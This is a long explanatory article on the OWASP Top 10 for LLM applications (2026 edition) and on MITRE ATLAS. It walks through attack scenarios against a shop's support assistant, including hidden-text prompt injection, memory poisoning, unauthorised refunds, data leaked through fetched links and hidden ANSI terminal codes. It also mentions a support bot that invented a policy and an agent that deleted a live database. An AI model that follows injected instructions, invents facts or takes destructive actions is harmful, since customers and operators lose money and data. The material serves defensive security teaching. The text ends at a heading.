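An attack that runs up the operator's bill is called "denial of wallet". SC Media reported that the 2025 edition already included it, but Invicti says OWASP has now rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry, the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the operator. The idea is older than language models. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry, CWE-405, that covers any product that lets an adversary consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work, according to the description reproduced by Backslash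 Security.

#### What one email can cost

Model providers usually charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. Suppose the shop pays $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These are round figures chosen for the example, and a team should put in its own provider's current prices. The cost of an email is then:

cost = model calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

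An agent may call the model again after each tool result, so a single email can lead to several calls. An attacker can exploit this by pasting a long book into an email and asking the assistant to check it against the shop's policies chapter by chapter.

| | Ordinary email | Costly email |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 10 |
| Input tokens per call | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 500 | 2,000 |
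| Cost to the shop | $0.0275 | $8.00 |

For the costly email, each call costs $0.75 for input and $0.05 for output, so ten calls cost $8.00, about 290 times the cost of the ordinary email. The attacker spends almost nothing to copy some text and send it. The shop might pay less than $8.00 if its provider discounts repeated input, and more if the assistant keeps retrying a failed step.

Published cost examples need checking. *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10*, a guide from StackHawk, which sells security testing, puts a 200,000-token request at $4 to $20 and says 500 of them could cost tens of thousands of dollars in under an hour. At that price, 500 requests would cost $2,000 to $10,000. The prices are also for models that are now old.

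#### Why a limit on requests fails

Suppose the shop accepts 20 emails a day from each customer. Twenty ordinary emails cost it $0.55, but 20 expensive ones cost $160. An attacker with 50 accounts could cost the shop $8,000 a day while keeping every account within the limit.

If the shop instead limits each customer to 100,000 tokens a day, counting input and output, an honest customer can still send 28 ordinary emails. The costly email needs 150,000 tokens for its first call, so the code rejects it before it reaches the model. Even if an attacker spent the whole allowance on output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, the shop would lose $2.50.

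The code has to count the input before each call and set a maximum length for the output, because the output's length isn't known in advance. It also has to count every call that an email sets off. Eilon Cohen of the AI security company Pillar Security told the security company ReversingLabs that one request can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, including searches, code execution and new cloud workloads. Cohen recommends limits on agent steps and tool calls, as well as budgets for each user and session. A circuit breaker, which halts an agent when its activity looks abnormal, also catches accidental failures such as an agent stuck in a loop.

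Request limits still help against a flood of small messages, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP continues to recommend them. But neither request limits nor a token allowance for each customer will stop someone who opens a thousand accounts, so the shop also needs a cap on its total spending. The cap prevents a large bill, but an attacker can use it to shut down the service. If the cap is $200 a day, 80 accounts that each use $2.50 will exhaust it, and the assistant will stop answering everyone. The shop can reduce the disruption by sending later emails to staff.

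Limiting losses from stolen credentials requires a spending cap on the model provider's side. In early 2025 Microsoft announced legal action against a group it accused of using stolen customer keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. The provider-side cap would still apply if a thief used the shop's key to call the model directly, bypassing the shop's code and its token allowances.

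### Misinformation (LLM07:2026)

OWASP defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. A model can produce it without interference because it generates plausible text whether or not it has the facts. Ambiguous questions and biased data make errors more likely.

In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, an AI code editor, told customers that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Some customers said they were cancelling, and a co-founder had to publicly correct the answer. The bot had no refund tool and changed no records, but people acted on what it told them.

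Software can act on a wrong answer too, and it won't complain in public first. In the shop's case, it could happen like this:

1. A customer asks whether she can still return a kettle that arrived 40 days ago. The shop allows 30 days, but the search also finds a supplier's 60-day terms for a different product. The model tells her she has 60 days.
2. The code stores the model's summary of the exchange, which records that she may return the kettle until day 60.
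3. On day 50 she sends it back and asks for her money. The model receives the note, treats it as the shop's decision and requests a refund.
4. The refund code confirms that the order is hers and the amount is correct. It doesn't check the date, so it pays.

The customer was honest throughout. The only visible mistake was in a reply that nobody at the shop read, and by step 4 the code had a well-formed request. If the refund had been larger, a member of staff might have approved it based on the same note.

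#### Is this a security problem?

Many security staff would call this a quality problem, because their work deals with adversaries and the kettle story has none. If every wrong answer counts as a security risk, a threat register could fill up with ordinary software faults, leaving the people who maintain it less time for attacks.

OWASP replies that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it drives a decision or a tool call, and that its incident record shows this happens more often than practitioners assume. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer loses three hours to it. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells code security tools, says the incident record also shows that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A count of incidents can't support that claim, because it doesn't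 measure what each incident cost.

The reply shows that these failures matter, but not who should deal with them. A better argument for keeping the entry is that the same control often works against both honest errors and attacks. If the refund code checks the delivery date, it blocks both the mistaken refund above and one that an attacker tries to get by planting a false note. The shop could reasonably record the threat in its register and make the head of support its owner. An assistant that only drafts text for an expert to correct probably doesn't need a row for misinformation.

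#### Checking before acting

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommended retrieval, fine-tuning and encouraging users to check answers against trusted sources. These measures make errors rarer, though the kettle story began with a retrieved document. According to Citadelo, the 2026 edition adds that applications should base claims on authoritative, current sources before acting on them, and follow a pattern called "Claim-Check-Act", which separates generating a claim from carrying out the action.

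In the shop, the model's claim would be that the kettle is within its return period. Ordinary code would look up the delivery date in the order database and allow the refund only if the date met the 30-day rule. This works because the database records the delivery date. Code can't check a claim such as "the customer's photograph shows a cracked base" in the same way, because there is no record to look up.

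A second model could examine the photograph, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Mend.io argues that a checker from the same model family misses the same errors as the model it checks. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it benefits from this argument, but the concern is reasonable. A person or a model from a different family is a better check but costs more.

In 2023 the entry was called Overreliance and placed the fault with users who trusted the model too much. The 2025 edition focused on the model's output instead, and the 2026 edition also covers programs and agents that act on that output.

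### Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026)

Improper Output Handling occurs when an application passes the model's text to another component without adequate checks. According to Respan, OWASP covers incorrect output under a separate entry, Misinformation, and checks on the model's input under Prompt Injection. An accurate answer can still do damage if a browser or database runs part of it as a command.

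#### Web pages

Suppose the shop's staff read the assistant's summaries in a web-based console. An attacker sends an email that contains a short piece of browser code and asks the assistant to quote it exactly. If the console inserts the summary into the page unchanged, the code runs in the browser of the next employee who opens it, with that employee's access to the console. This is cross-site scripting, with the model relaying the code from the email to the page.

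The usual defence is output encoding, which stops the browser from running the code. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises encoding output according to where it will go, because text that is safe in the body of a page may be unsafe inside a script. Developers must therefore know everywhere the output goes. If someone later adds a dashboard and forgets to encode the output it displays, the vulnerability comes back.

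The same centre advises against ever running model output automatically as a program. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, describes an older case, CVE-2024-5565, in Vanna.AI, a tool that answers questions about databases. The tool had a model write code for a chart and then ran whatever the model wrote, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run code of their choosing.

#### Terminals

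A terminal is the text window in which engineers type commands and read logs. ANSI escape codes are character sequences that control the display instead of appearing as text. They can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a 2024 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, described how prompt injection could make a model produce these codes. Any command-line tool that printed the model's output unfiltered would then pass them to the terminal.

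In *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits showed how ANSI terminal codes could hide text from a user of the Model Context Protocol. Its researchers put an escape code before a passage that referred to downloads from a particular server. The code turned the letters white and left the background at its default colour, which the researchers say is white in most terminals. A user could not see the passage, but a model could still process it. The white text would be readable on a dark screen, but an attacker could choose another colour.

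The shop's logs could expose it, because engineers may open them in a terminal when something goes wrong. Removing control characters from the model's text before printing or storing it takes little effort and works well if every tool does it. The 2026 edition names terminals and code editors as places where output needs this treatment.

#### Programs that fetch links

The image-link attack described under Prompt Injection works because many programs fetch a web address as soon as it appears in a message. OWASP now lists such programs under Improper Output Handling.

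Fetching the link from the company's own servers creates a different risk, called server-side request forgery. A server inside the shop's network can open its internal stock system, which outsiders normally can't. If that server fetches any address the model writes, an attacker can use the model to make the server request data from the stock system, and perhaps read the result.

The safest choice is not to fetch addresses from model output. If the shop needs images, its code can allow only addresses on an approved list. That list has to be short, because an approved site that redirects visitors or lets anybody upload files may give the attacker a way around it.

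OWASP also added insecure code written by coding assistants to this entry. The same kind of failure occurs when a programmer puts such code into a live product without reviewing it. The 2025 Misinformation entry already warned that models recommend insecure software libraries, so a team mapping old findings to the 2026 edition may have to choose between the two labels or use both.

### Designing for a model that will be fooled

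All these controls sit outside the model, in line with OWASP's central advice in the 2026 edition. Cyber Security News attributes that advice to project leads Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP instead advises teams to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to the database attacks that careful programmers can avoid. He now considers it unavoidable, and says attackers are improving faster than models are getting better at detecting them. He gave no measurement for that comparison, but even a model that resists nearly every attack needs limits on what it can do when one succeeds.

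Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, supports the advice because a model's behaviour is inexact but permissions can be exact, since a credential either opens a record or doesn't. He would spend less on hardening the model's input and more on limiting what the model can reach. Citadelo is more cautious and would keep input filtering, but at a lower priority.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP in principle but expects companies to misread the advice and add more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it behaves differently each time it runs. He would rather give agents more agency to find and repair their own faults, with fast feedback when something fails. Feedback helps with errors that a team can reverse, but it comes too late once a thief has the money. A limit on the refund tool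 can be set without predicting what the agent will do.

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Few large companies have a reliable inventory of the AI components that can act on their systems, according to Mend.io, which sells a product that compiles one. Any team can start one by asking which credentials its models use.

#### An attack on the support assistant

Suppose the shop built its refund tool with all three faults from the table under Excessive Agency. The tool also returns the name and address of the customer whose order it refunds. An attacker who once bought a £20 mug proceeds as follows:

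1. The attacker emails a question about the mug, with instructions hidden in white text. The model follows them and writes a false summary, which records that a manager has approved refunds on ten orders to a new card. The attacker guessed the order numbers, which run in sequence. This step is prompt injection (LLM01:2026), and the false note persists in memory.
2. A week later the attacker writes, "Please go ahead with what we agreed." That email contains nothing for a filter to catch. The model relies on the note and concludes that the shop owes the refunds, which is misinformation (LLM07:2026).
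3. The model requests ten refunds, worth £600 in all, to the attacker's card. The tool accepts any order and any card and pays without approval. This is excessive agency (LLM03:2026).
4. Some requests time out. The assistant retries them again and again, and sends the whole input to the model each time. The bill grows through unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026).
5. The original instructions also told the model to copy a link into its note. The model now adds the ten customers' names and addresses to that link and includes it in its latest summary. When an employee opens the summary, the staff console fetches the link and sends the data to the attacker. The console handled the output improperly (LLM10:2026), and the result is sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026).

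Now suppose the shop has limited the tool's permissions to the verified sender's own orders. Steps 1 and 2 happen as before, and the attack still works on the model. At step 3 the payment system rejects all ten requests because the orders belong to other people. Its refusal contains no names or addresses, so the link in step 5 carries no customer data. The retries in step 4 could still cost money, so the shop also needs its cap on agent steps, because a permission limit doesn't stop an agent from repeating a failed request.

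The attacker can still try for a refund on the mug, because that order does belong to the sender. If the shop's code also requires payment to the original card and no more than the original price, the most the attacker can get from this account is £20. Someone with a hundred accounts and a hundred mugs could get £2,000, and each refund would pass the checks. To catch that, the shop would have to track the total it refunds each day and stop automatic payments when it is unusually high.

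## How does OWASP rank the risks, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

The attack on the shop's support assistant involved six of OWASP's ten entries. Anyone who records such an attack in an incident database has to decide whether to count it once, under a single entry, or six times. These choices affect the ranking for the first time in the 2026 edition, because OWASP combined its usual vote with a count of incidents.

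### The vote and the incident record

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as they had for earlier editions. ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti describe the method but don't say exactly how many people voted or how OWASP recruited them.

For the incident record, the project collected 7,714 reports from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each report to a category. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the reports had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about one in seven, had no effect on the ranking. If reports about some risks tend to be vaguer, leaving out the vague reports will have pushed those risks down the ranking.

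OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leads justify this split by saying that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of incident data could wrongly override practitioners' judgement. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to factor into the decision.

### What counts as an incident

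OWASP describes its corpus as thousands of real-world AI security incidents. But a vulnerability database records flaws, which may never have harmed anyone.

A similar public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* by the developer emmanuelgjr, defines "incident" broadly. It includes real breaches, published flaws, attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, findings from security tests, and an entry for each type of attack in two automated testing tools. It held 7,725 records in June 2026, according to its announcement on a Hugging Face forum. That is very close to OWASP's 7,714, but OWASP's announcement doesn't name its sources, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

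One flaw can appear in a CVE record, a supplier's notice and several blog posts, so without merging, the most publicised flaws would count several times. emmanuelgjr merges records that share a CVE number, source identifier or web address, and records that have very similar titles and are dated within a year of each other.

The *Agent Incident Registry* from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, separates actual harm from attacks that researchers have only shown to be possible. A count that mixes the two still shows which weaknesses people are finding, so Enkrypt AI goes too far in arguing that "the counts mean nothing". But a mixed count is a poor measure of damage, because EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated, and the Replit agent's deletion of a live database would each add one to the total.

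### Testing the obvious formula

The weights don't determine the order until one knows what OWASP multiplied by them. ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti all report the weights without the formula. The simplest candidate is an average of places, with the lowest result ranked first:

combined place = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place by incidents

Prompt Injection came first in the vote, but it falls outside the top ten by incident count alone. It therefore ranked eleventh at best on that measure, and OWASP must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories. Its combined score would be (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5 if it ranked eleventh by incidents, or 3.75 if it ranked twelfth. An entry that came third on both measures would score 3 and rank above it.

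Sensitive Information Disclosure looks like such an entry. Citadelo reports that OWASP calls it the one place near the top where the vote and the incidents fully agree. For Prompt Injection to stay first under this formula, the entry that came second in the vote would have to be ninth or lower by incidents, and the third-placed entry would have to be sixth or lower. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement Citadelo reports, so OWASP almost certainly didn't just average the places.

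An average of scores could produce the published order if the vote counted three times as much as incidents. Suppose voters gave Prompt Injection 95 points out of 100 and Sensitive Information Disclosure 70, and the incident counts converted to 5 and 60 points. The combined scores would be 72.5 and 67.5, which leaves Prompt Injection first. Prompt Injection stays ahead of another entry as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident score.

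OWASP may also have grouped the entries into tiers and let the incidents move each one by at most one tier. The project leads said that a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when perception and evidence are far apart, but they could equally have been describing loosely what the weights tend to do.

The reported gaps also suggest that OWASP worked with something other than rank positions. Respan and Invicti both say Misinformation had the widest gap between vote and incidents, yet Prompt Injection's gap was at least ten places. Misinformation's gap could be wider only if voters ranked it twelfth or lower on a longer list of candidates. To reproduce the ranking, a reader would need the vote totals, the number of incidents in each category and the formula.

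### What moved between editions

The table uses the 2026 names and follows Respan's mapping of the older entries. A dash means that the 2023 list had no equivalent.

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
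| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Unbounded Consumption climbed further than Excessive Agency, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list. The evidence for Excessive Agency's rise is stronger, because the risk ranked high both with voters and by incidents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which sells password and access software, told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects what companies now build. Most LLM applications were simple chat tools when the list began, but by 2026 it was normal to build agents that had memory and file access and carried out multi-step tasks.

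The reason for Unbounded Consumption's rise is less clear. Mend.io attributes it to the practitioners' vote, because companies could now see the cost on their invoices. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by Superblocks, which sells tools for building internal business software, says incident data raised it above where the vote alone would have put it. Mend.io's explanation fits better with Invicti's account, which names only Prompt Injection and Misinformation as entries where the vote and the data differed sharply. The 2026 vote totals would show which explanation is right.

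Ranks can also be hard to compare across editions. This entry was fourth in 2023, as Model Denial of Service, tenth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. OWASP changed the definition each time, so these changes in rank are weak evidence that the danger fell and then rose.

When some entries rise in the ranking, others must also fall. Three entries rose by a total of nine places, so the others fell by a total of nine. Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning each dropped one place only because Excessive Agency passed them, so their drops don't show that either risk declined.

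Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created the OWASP tool DockSec, says Improper Output Handling fell in the ranking because every risk above it became more urgent. He may be right, but the order would look the same if output handling had become safer and the other risks had not changed. Readers would need comparable scores from both editions to tell which happened.

### Why prompt injection is scarce in the incident record

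Prompt Injection ranks low by number of incidents, but it could still account for as many as 603 of the 6,639 sorted reports (9%), assuming each report has one label and at least ten categories rank above it.

OWASP attributes injection's low place to what it calls a defence effect. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP argues that teams work so hard to stop injection that fewer clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a low count doesn't show that the defences are unnecessary.

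However, it fits poorly with OWASP's admission that nobody can reliably prevent injection and with Wilson's view that attackers are outpacing detection. If both are right, many injections should be succeeding. OWASP could answer that companies contain the successful ones, so nothing worth reporting happens. But permission limits and human approvals also contain the failures listed under Excessive Agency, which still ranks high by incidents. Containment alone therefore doesn't explain why injection is scarce in the incident record.

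#### Under-reporting

A victim may never notice an injection. In the image-link attack, the user gets a normal summary while the private text goes to the attacker. A company that notices an injection may fix its application without reporting the attack, particularly if it has no legal duty to report it.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harms involving AI, and anyone can submit one. MIT researchers who work with these reports warn that the dataset inevitably has some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. A chatbot's false answer is much easier to report than a hidden instruction, because the user can screenshot the answer.

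#### Databases built for product flaws

EchoLeak has a CVE number because Microsoft sells Copilot to many customers and could issue a fix. A similar attack on the shop's own assistant would probably not get one, because nobody else runs that software. Much of the risk from prompt injection is in applications that companies build for themselves.

Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* groups 6,086 AI-related CVEs by the part of the system affected. It puts 755 under data pipelines and only 363, or 6.0%, under agentic AI. Of the 102 that involved Model Context Protocol servers, 95 dated from 2025, so a new kind of software can have few recorded flaws until researchers start examining it. The figures don't show how many flaws involved prompt injection, because Trend Micro sorted them by component rather than by method of attack.

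#### Labelling

A report often describes an attack's consequence better than its cause. If an injected email makes an assistant leak a contract, a classifier may file the report under Sensitive Information Disclosure. If the injection triggers a refund, the label may be Excessive Agency. The vulnerability in Vanna.AI, where prompt injection led the program to run an attacker's code, could be filed under Improper Output Handling.

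Trend Micro let its groups overlap, so its 6,086 flaws produced 8,204 entries, an average of about 1.35 per flaw. OWASP's categories overlap at least as much, so its result depends heavily on whether the classifiers could assign more than one label.

Classifiers also make mistakes. MIT's researchers say the labels from their language-model classifier match expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts' labels match each other, but they expect some to be wrong. ReversingLabs gives no accuracy figure for OWASP's classifiers.

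#### What would decide between the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, but each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence effect | Similar applications suffer more successful injections when their defences are weaker | Attempts and successes at many companies, with details of their defences |
| Under-reporting | Injections make up a larger share of private records than of public ones | Case files from insurers and firms that investigate breaches |
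| Databases built for product flaws | Injections are scarcer in vulnerability databases than in broader records of attacks | OWASP's counts for each source, and a wider sample of attacks |
| Labelling | Many injections sit under the entry for their consequence | A random sample of OWASP's reports that people have relabelled by hand |

OWASP could check the labels without collecting new data. If two people relabelled 400 reports chosen at random, they could estimate a share of around 9% to within about three percentage points. The defence effect is the hardest to test, because companies rarely publish the attacks they stopped.

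Labelling and database design are the better-supported explanations so far, because both follow from how the records are made. OWASP's argument for the defence effect, as Infosecurity Magazine and Respan report it, is based on reasoning, not measurement.

The reason public counts of injections are low matters to a team judging its own defences. Invicti concludes that the defences are working, which follows only if they are the main reason for the low counts. If victims don't notice injections, or databases have no place to record them, the counts would be just as low even if everyone's filters were useless.

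### Why misinformation is common in it

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Respan says the incident data raised it several places above where the vote alone would have put it. Its two-place rise since 2025 doesn't measure this effect, because the 2026 voters may have ranked it differently from the 2025 voters.

Invicti thinks teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past, when a wrong answer usually stayed in a chat window. Patel adds that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about rather than what has caused harm in recorded incidents. Both explanations imply that the voters' view of the risk is out of date.

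The choice of databases may explain part of the gap instead. AIMultiple, a business technology research firm, keeps a catalogue of agent failures. Its largest category is defamation and fabrication, such as invented accusations and fake legal citations. Among security exploits alone, the largest category is goal hijacking, usually by prompt injection. Which category ranks first therefore depends on whether the reader includes failures with no attacker.

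Something similar could happen with OWASP's corpus. Suppose 1,600 of its sorted reports came from the AI-harm database, and half of those described false answers. Misinformation would have at least 800 reports. If OWASP had taken a random half of the harm reports, Misinformation would have only about 400 from that source, even though false answers were just as common in the world. OWASP had good reason to include harms that a vulnerability database would miss, but Misinformation's rank depends on how many it included.

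Voters may also have been judging something other than how often each harm has been recorded. A security specialist can know that false answers are common and still vote for attacks, because attackers, unlike ordinary errors, adapt. Some recorded harms also have little to do with a given company. A chatbot that falsely says a real person committed a crime has harmed that person, but the case is almost no help in judging whether the shop's refund code checks delivery dates.

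### Voters, sponsors and the number ten

The volunteers who rank AI risks are not a random sample of people who run AI systems. They probably include many security researchers and few people from organisations such as a small housing association with a chatbot. Mend.io thinks specialists are attuned to attacks and underrate failures that involve no attacker. Supporters of the vote reply that practitioners who attack and defend these systems every day know things that public databases miss. That is a fair reason to keep the vote. The incident data now provides some check on it, but because the data carries only a quarter of the weight, it can correct only a large error.

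Commercial interests are a further reason to doubt the ranking. The project's newest sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, all sell security products, and Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products. The announcement of the 2026 list includes praise from several suppliers. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Citadelo and Respan report that OWASP placed its highest confidence in Sensitive Information Disclosure.

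This shows how a supplier can present the list to suit its products, but it isn't evidence that sponsors changed the ranking. OWASP points to the breadth of its contributors. The advice to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool is awkward for companies that sell prompt filters, though more convenient for those that sell controls on agents. OWASP could ease the suspicion by publishing separate voting results for people who work for security suppliers and people who don't.

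How broadly OWASP defines an entry affects its rank. Suppose one entry covers 800 incidents and the next covers 500. If the larger entry were split into two equal parts, each would have 400 incidents and rank below the other entry. Merging entries has the opposite effect. OWASP keeps the list short enough to remember by putting new kinds of attack into existing entries, but this means an entry can gain incidents because its definition grew. The limit of ten also means that a risk in eleventh place gets no entry, however close it came.

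OWASP claims more for its data than the ranking requires. According to ReversingLabs, the project leads say they now have evidence for their central advice about containing the damage. The advice is sound, but a count of failures by category can't show that companies with better containment suffered less damage. To show that, OWASP would have to compare companies that followed the advice with similar ones that didn't.

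### What a rank means for one organisation

The list ranks the risks but doesn't show how far apart they are, so third place could be far more dangerous than fourth or almost level with it. The incident count doesn't show how likely either risk is, because that also depends on how many applications were exposed. If 603 prompt injections hit different applications in a year, and 50,000 applications were in use, about 1.2% were affected. With five million in use, the figure would be about 0.01%.

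Respan says OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, so OWASP can estimate what share of tested applications has a given flaw. The LLM list does not yet have comparable data behind it.

Even a good average ranking would need adjusting for each system. Wherever OWASP ranks Excessive Agency, a tool that drafts marketing copy for an editor has little exposure to it if the tool cannot access customer data or take actions, while the risk deserves close attention for the shop's assistant, which can pay out money.

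The ranking gives a useful starting order to a team that has no evidence of its own. A large group of specialists think the entries near the top deserve attention, and the case is stronger for Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, where the incidents also support the ranking. The votes and the incidents aren't fully independent measures, since voters read about the same incidents, but they have different faults. Misinformation's position is a reason to check whether anything acts on the model's answers without verifying them.

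The shop can learn more about its own likelihood of attack by checking 5,000 randomly chosen past emails, including any hidden text, and counting how many contain instructions aimed at the assistant. If staff find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, and one person who discovers the refund tool could quickly raise it.

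## Where do new warnings come from, and how often do they change?

OWASP published no new edition of its LLM list between November 2024 and August 2026. During those 21 months, Microsoft patched EchoLeak and Replit's agent deleted a live database. A list that changes so rarely can't be anyone's main source of news about attacks, even though OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours.

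MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, new CVE records appear all the time, and OWASP collects recent cases in quarterly round-ups. NIST's documents change more slowly.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS breaks an attack into smaller steps than OWASP's list does. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security supplier Vectra AI, sums up tactics as the "why" and techniques as the "how". A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have narrower versions, called sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques, and case studies, which each describe an attack as a series of techniques.

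An entry's identifier shows what kind of entry it is. In AML.T0002.001, for example, AML.T0002 is the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts, and the last three digits identify its sub-technique Models. Identifiers for tactics contain TA, and those for case studies contain CS.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen, including Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration, correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are specific to AI. In AI Model Access, the attacker gains a way to use or study a model. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares the attack, for example by training a similar model to practise on.

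The earlier attack on the shop's support assistant shows that MITRE's techniques are more detailed than OWASP's categories. The white text in the email is LLM Prompt Injection, which MITRE places under Execution. The model's false summary is AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, under Persistence, because it lets the attacker resume a week later. The model's request for the ten refunds is AI Agent Tool Invocation. An engineer can test for each of these separately, which is harder with a label as broad as LLM01:2026.

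Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

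These levels don't measure likelihood or difficulty. In release 2026.07, MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers for details of a victim's AI as only Feasible, although anyone with a web browser can do it, presumably because it has no record of an attacker doing so. A single real incident makes a technique Realized, so that label covers methods used once as well as those used every day.

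### How quickly ATLAS grows

Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. In October 2025 MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in which an attacker who controls one system moves on to others.

Published totals for the other kinds of entry disagree. Vectra AI counts 84 techniques in version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and says version 5.4.0 added more in February 2026. An unsigned web page called *MITRE ATLAS* also lists 84 techniques, but for version 5.4.0, along with 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. Both technique counts could be right if the February additions were all sub-techniques. The case study count looks low because MITRE's case studies from that month are numbered up to AML.CS0051, which would mean there were already 52 if MITRE numbers them from zero without gaps, as it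 does its tactics.

MITRE publishes the catalogue as a data file, so anyone who needs exact totals can count the entries. They should count by identifier, because the file labels both techniques and sub-techniques as "technique". The public repository that holds the data also includes a changelog listing what each release changed, according to its index page on Ecosyste.ms, *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. Vectra AI says the catalogue is also available in STIX 2.1, a standard format that security programs use to exchange information about threats.

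The ATLAS catalogue can grow because more people work on it, so its growth doesn't show that attacks have become more common. Much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop or update the catalogue through more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The sixteen contributing organisations included several security suppliers, banks such as Lloyds and JPMorganChase, and a hospital group, so ATLAS also draws on organisations that have their own systems to protect.

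#### Monthly releases

MITRE's updates page for ATLAS lists 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025. That is about one every three months, though the longest gap, in 2024, was seven months. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases.

A team that follows a monthly catalogue will want a program to pick out what is new. Comparing each entry's description with the one in the previous release is safer than relying on its modification date. In release 2026.07, listing every entry with a recent modification date would flag far too many. The first seven techniques and sub-techniques in the file all date from May 2021, but all were modified on 27 May 2026. MITRE probably edited them in bulk, perhaps to add the field that marks entries as relevant to predictive, generative or agentic AI.

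Names can change too. In September 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. If a register cites only the old name, readers will look for an entry that no longer seems to exist, so each row should give the identifier and the release the team consulted.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE also publishes analyses of particular events. On 9 February 2026 it released an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through its user's files, programs and accounts.

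Beardslee (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*, says the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched the OpenClaw assistant in November 2025. It became hugely popular in late January 2026 and changed its name twice in four days, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. It could run any command on the user's computer, stored passwords and keys as plain text, kept a lasting memory and accepted unvetted plug-ins.

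MITRE (2026) examined four cases. Security researchers found or demonstrated all of them, so although MITRE calls them incidents, none describes a known victim.

#### Open control panels

A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could read the configuration file, which held credentials for other applications connected to the agent. The researcher could also type requests into the chat window, and used the agent's skills (OpenClaw's name for its plug-ins) to gain full control of the container, the walled-off part of the computer in which the agent ran. None of this required a clever exploit, because the owners had left the interfaces open to strangers.

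#### A poisoned skill

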